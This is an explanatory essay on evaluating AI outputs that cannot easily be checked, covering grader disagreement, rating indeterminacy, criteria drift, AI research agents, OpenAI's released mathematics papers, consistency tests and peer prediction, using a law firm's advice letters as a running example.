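Experts often disagree about open-ended work, as the GDPval graders did. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5% of decisions and rejected 75% of each other's choices. The decisions therefore depended partly on the papers themselves, but one committee's verdict was a poor guide to another's.

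These figures don't show why the graders disagreed. Some may have been careless, and others may have lacked information or understood the instructions differently. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls a task ambiguous if the instructions leave out necessary context, and vague if they rely on a poorly defined concept. Two lawyers might disagree about a letter advising against an appeal because they don't know whether the client can afford to lose, or because nobody has defined "a fair account of the chance of success". The firm can fix both problems. But more information won't settle the disagreement between lawyers who think a letter should recommend one course of action and those who think it should set out the options and leave the choice to the client.

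To find out how much of the disagreement is due to carelessness, the firm can ask its lawyers to grade some letters again a month later, without seeing their earlier verdicts. Suppose two lawyers disagree on 20% of letters, and each of them reverses 5% of their own verdicts. If random slips were the only cause, they would disagree with each other on only about 5% of letters. Let *d* be the share of letters on which they hold opposite settled views. Then

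0.20 = 0.95*d* + 0.05(1 − *d*),

which makes *d* about 17%, or one letter in six.

A lawyer can hold a settled view and still be wrong, for instance because they missed a recent ruling. The two lawyers should therefore grade separately and then compare their reasons. If one changes their mind on hearing about the ruling, the firm can correct the label. If they know the same facts and still disagree, the firm should record both verdicts.

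### One verdict per letter

Evaluators usually ask each grader for one verdict and combine the verdicts into a single label, which hides the fact that some letters were borderline. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) calls it rating indeterminacy when a grader could reasonably give more than one verdict.

Suppose 60 of 100 letters are clearly fit to send, 20 are clearly unfit, and the lawyers think either verdict would be reasonable for the other 20. When they have to choose, they reject those 20 to be safe. The firm then uses their labels to compare two judge models.

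| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on the 80 clear letters | 70 | 80 |
| Verdict on the 20 borderline letters | Rejects all | Passes all |
| Agreement with the single labels | 90% | 80% |
| Verdicts that the lawyers consider reasonable | 90% | 100% |

Judge B gives no unreasonable verdicts, but the firm would choose Judge A because it agrees more often with the single labels.

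The same thing can happen when the firm compares models that write letters. Suppose 65 of a rival model's 100 letters are clearly fit to send and five are borderline. If borderline letters count as unfit, the rival wins 65 to 60. If they count as fit, it loses 70 to 80.

The study on rating indeterminacy tested eight models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Each judge picked one verdict and, separately, marked every verdict that would be reasonable. On a task about the fluency of summaries, judges that picked the negative verdict also accepted the positive one 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best for this task on one common measure of agreement with people's single verdicts, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at estimating how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. Across all the tasks, judges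 chosen by the usual methods performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by a method that allows for several reasonable verdicts.

However, the people in these datasets had given only single verdicts, so the researchers had to assume how often those people would also have accepted the alternative. The researchers tried a range of assumptions based on their measurements of the models. The results therefore show how badly single labels can mislead an evaluator, but not how often this happens.

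The firm could fix this with fairly little extra work. It could add a third option, "reasonable lawyers could decide either way", or ask its lawyers to mark every verdict they would accept. If it has a large set of single labels, it could collect both kinds of verdict for some of the letters and use them to adjust the rest. In the study, 100 items rated both ways worked almost as well as complete data.

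### Standards that change during grading

A grader's standards can also change. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software professionals use EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a model's outputs. Most of them worked on a prompt that asked a model to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets. The participants marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen searched for checks that matched their marks.

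Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how common this was, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, in which people work out the criteria they need to grade outputs through the grading itself.

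Drift can produce a pass rate that fits neither the old standard nor the new one. Suppose 70% of the firm's letters meet every criterion, and another 15% fail only because they leave out the likely cost. The lawyers reject these letters in the first half of a sample of 200, then decide that clients can ask about cost by phone and pass them in the second half. The measured pass rate is about 77.5%, but the true figure is 70% by the old standard and 85% by the new one. Telling graders to be consistent doesn't solve this. One participant in the study twice marked an output as bad just to match earlier marks, without believing it was bad.

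Deciding what counts as an error before running a test, as advised earlier, therefore requires a trial stage. The lawyers could grade 50 letters, revising their criteria as they go, and then apply the final version to a fresh sample. This makes the labels consistent, but it doesn't show whether the new standard is better. Reading many letters may have taught the lawyers what clients need, or it may have got them used to the model's usual faults. A lawyer who hasn't read any of the letters could review the new criteria to help the firm tell which.

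The study was small, and most participants worked on the same simple task, so it doesn't show how much criteria usually drift. But the participants were experienced, and if their standards for picking out names could change within one session, standards for legal advice could easily change too.

### Research that few people can judge

For original research, the main difficulty is finding someone who knows enough to grade it. Kirgis and colleagues dealt with this by giving AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asking researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. The agents could not look up the answers, and the graders had already spent months on the same questions. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a model that works with tables.

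For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for running experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed most of the technical problems they met, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents had started with reasonable ideas similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. In one case, the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the author who graded that paper called "a huge leap".

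The authors knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers who ran the study were also known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But another expert could check most of the faults the authors found, and both papers broke the conference's page limit. When the researchers repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw many of the same failures. The study is good evidence that these agents could do the engineering without doing good research, at least on these two questions. It provides little evidence of how often agents would succeed on other questions or with newer models.

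This method also works only when people have already done the research. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts on October 6, 2026 is a case where they hadn't. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, an unreleased model produced the papers after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. The papers cover 372 groups of results, and an independent panel that advised OpenAI on the release did not endorse them.

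Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. OpenAI acknowledges that the others may contain errors. It was more cautious with its earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, for which it helped put the proofs into Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

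Problems appeared within a day. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI withdrew three papers on October 7 because a sign error in one also affected the other two. It also revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that its own audit found the problems. Infobae's article, the most recent of these reports, still reports three withdrawals.

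The three withdrawals out of 722 reflect only errors that someone had already found, and few people could have read many of the papers by then, so the error rate may be higher than 0.4%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Readers may struggle to find them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

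For now, someone who wants to use a result should check whether it has a Lean proof. If it does, they still have to check that the Lean statement matches the paper's claim. If it doesn't, the paper may suggest a promising approach, but building years of work on the result would be risky.

### Relying on the spread of expert opinion

When nobody can say which output is right, evaluators can replace *p* with the share of qualified people who would accept the output. If seven of ten lawyers would send a letter, *p* becomes 70%, though with so few lawyers the 95% Wilson interval runs from 40% to 89%. Users need to know this share if the output has to satisfy another expert, such as a partner at the firm or a conference reviewer.

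Different kinds of disagreement can also produce the same average. If half of the lawyers approve of every letter and half approve of none, the average is 50%, just as it would be if every lawyer were undecided about every letter. In the first case, the firm should find out why the two groups disagree and ask the client which approach they prefer.

More seriously, experts can agree and be wrong. All ten lawyers might apply a court rule that has since changed. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, 12 of the researchers' collaborators predicted beforehand how the agents would do. Of the 11 who answered a question about technical problems, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The agents got past every such obstacle except one software bug. Anyone relying on the majority view would have underestimated the agents' engineering.

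### Waiting for outcomes

Sometimes an answer that can't be checked now can be checked later against events. If the firm's letters estimate each client's chance of winning an appeal, the firm can later compare those estimates with the courts' decisions. If the estimates are accurate, about 30 of 100 appeals given a 30% chance should succeed. This tests the estimates without relying on the lawyers' opinions, but even with 100 appeals, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. The test is also slow, and the firm may be using a different model by the time the courts have decided.

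A few outcomes are weak evidence of whether a forecast was accurate. The collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent would write a paper good enough for at least a weak recommendation to accept, and both papers fell short. Two failures would happen 49% of the time if each paper independently had a 30% chance of success, and 81% of the time if each had a 10% chance, so the results hardly help to choose between the two estimates.

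Relying on a model also affects which outcomes the user sees. Suppose the model tells 100 of a firm's clients that they have a 10% chance of winning an appeal, when the real chance is 40%. If none of them appeals as a result, the firm never learns that about 40 would have won. Its records could show that the model's estimates were accurate for other clients who did appeal, while the model keeps discouraging people with good cases.

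The outcome of a single case doesn't show whether the advice was good, because a client with a 90% chance of winning may still lose. Outcomes are most useful for testing stated probabilities over many cases, and much less useful for judging a letter's explanation or tone.

### Checking the parts

Another approach is to split an output into claims and check as many as possible. A lawyer can compare the deadline in a letter with the court's order and look up each case that the letter cites. Suppose a letter makes 20 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 82%. If the lawyer can check 15 of them and correct any errors, the chance rises to 95%. But the five she can't check may be the hardest to get right. If one of them is the advice on whether to appeal, and it has only a 70% chance of being right, the chance that the whole letter is right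 falls to about 67%.

A Lean proof is the most thorough version of this method, since a computer checks every step. A person has to check only the definitions and the statement of the result, which are usually much shorter than the proof. But Lean doesn't show whether the result is new or interesting. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found solutions that other people had already published.

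An answer can also be bad even when each part of it is correct. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents supplied code to reproduce every result in their papers, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, but one paper's conclusion didn't follow from its results. Similarly, every sentence in a letter can be true while the letter leaves out the client's best argument. To notice the omission, someone has to know what the letter should have contained.

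### Consistency tests and peer prediction

A user can test a model without knowing the correct answers or having experts judge quality, by asking the same question in different words and seeing whether the answers conflict. Suppose the firm asks each of 1,000 deadline questions in two different wordings, and the model gives conflicting dates for 100 of them. At least one date in each of those 100 pairs must be wrong, so at least 100 of the 2,000 answers are wrong and the model's accuracy is at most 95%. The test sets no lower limit on accuracy, because a model that always applies an outdated court rule gives the same wrong date both times.

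*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that judge models' scores varied so much between runs that, in the worst case, they were almost arbitrary. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. The researchers also rejected the papers, so the reviewer may have been right. But the study included no good papers, so it can't show whether the reviewer would have accepted one.

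Conflicting answers from different models are also hard to interpret. The mathematician in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's new results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". That is a reason to check the proof, but GPT-5.6 Sol could itself be wrong.

Peer prediction is a way of rewarding graders for honest work when nobody knows the right verdicts. One version scores two graders by how much more often they agree about the same letter than about different letters:

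score = agreement on the same letter − agreement on different letters.

Suppose 80% of letters are fit to send, and two graders are each right about 90% of them, with independent errors. When both grade the same letter, their verdicts match 82% of the time. When they grade different letters, their verdicts match about 62% of the time. The score is the difference, about 20 percentage points. A grader who passes every letter without reading it scores zero, because that grader's verdicts match the other's equally often in both comparisons.

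A positive score shows that the graders are responding to something in the letters, but that may not be quality. Suppose half of the letters are long and both graders pass only the long ones. They always agree when they grade the same letter and agree half of the time when they grade different letters, so their score is 50 points, much higher than the careful graders' score. This is a serious risk with judge models, which tend to favour longer outputs. Two judges trained on similar text may also share other mistakes. Using different kinds of grader reduces this risk, but the score alone can't show whether a shared bias remains.

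### Does calibrated reliance need a right answer?

The idea of calibrated reliance makes sense for an unchecked proof because the proof is either valid or invalid. A user may have no good way to estimate the chance that it is valid, but if it is invalid, that fact could show that they relied on it too much.

For a disputed letter, there may be no such fact. Suppose reviewing a letter costs $25 and sending an unfit one costs $100. The firm should then send letters unreviewed only if more than 75% are fit. In the earlier example, 60% are fit if borderline letters count as unfit, and 80% if they count as fit, so the firm should review every letter under the first standard and none under the second. Labelling more letters won't resolve this, because the lawyers already agree on which ones are borderline. Someone who says the firm relies on the model too much is then arguing for a stricter standard.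 On this view, calibrated reliance has no definite meaning here, and using the spread of expert opinion instead measures only how well reliance matches opinion.

The best reply is that reliance depends on the user's purpose, not on a standard everyone must share. A client who wants a clear recommendation and one who wants to see all the options can each say what would make a letter useful to them. It is then a matter of fact how often the model's letters meet that need and how serious the consequences are when they don't. Criteria drift complicates this, because clients may discover what they want only after reading some letters. But they can settle on a standard after a trial, as graders can, and the firm can then measure how often new letters meet it.

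The reply is more convincing, because people have to choose a standard before they can say what any error costs. The disagreement often won't affect the decision. If a review costs $5 instead of $25, the threshold is 95%, and the firm should review every letter whether 60% or 80% are fit to send. If a review costs $50, the threshold is 50%, and the firm should send every letter without review under either standard. The firm has to decide whether borderline letters are good enough for its clients only when the threshold lies between 60% and 80%.
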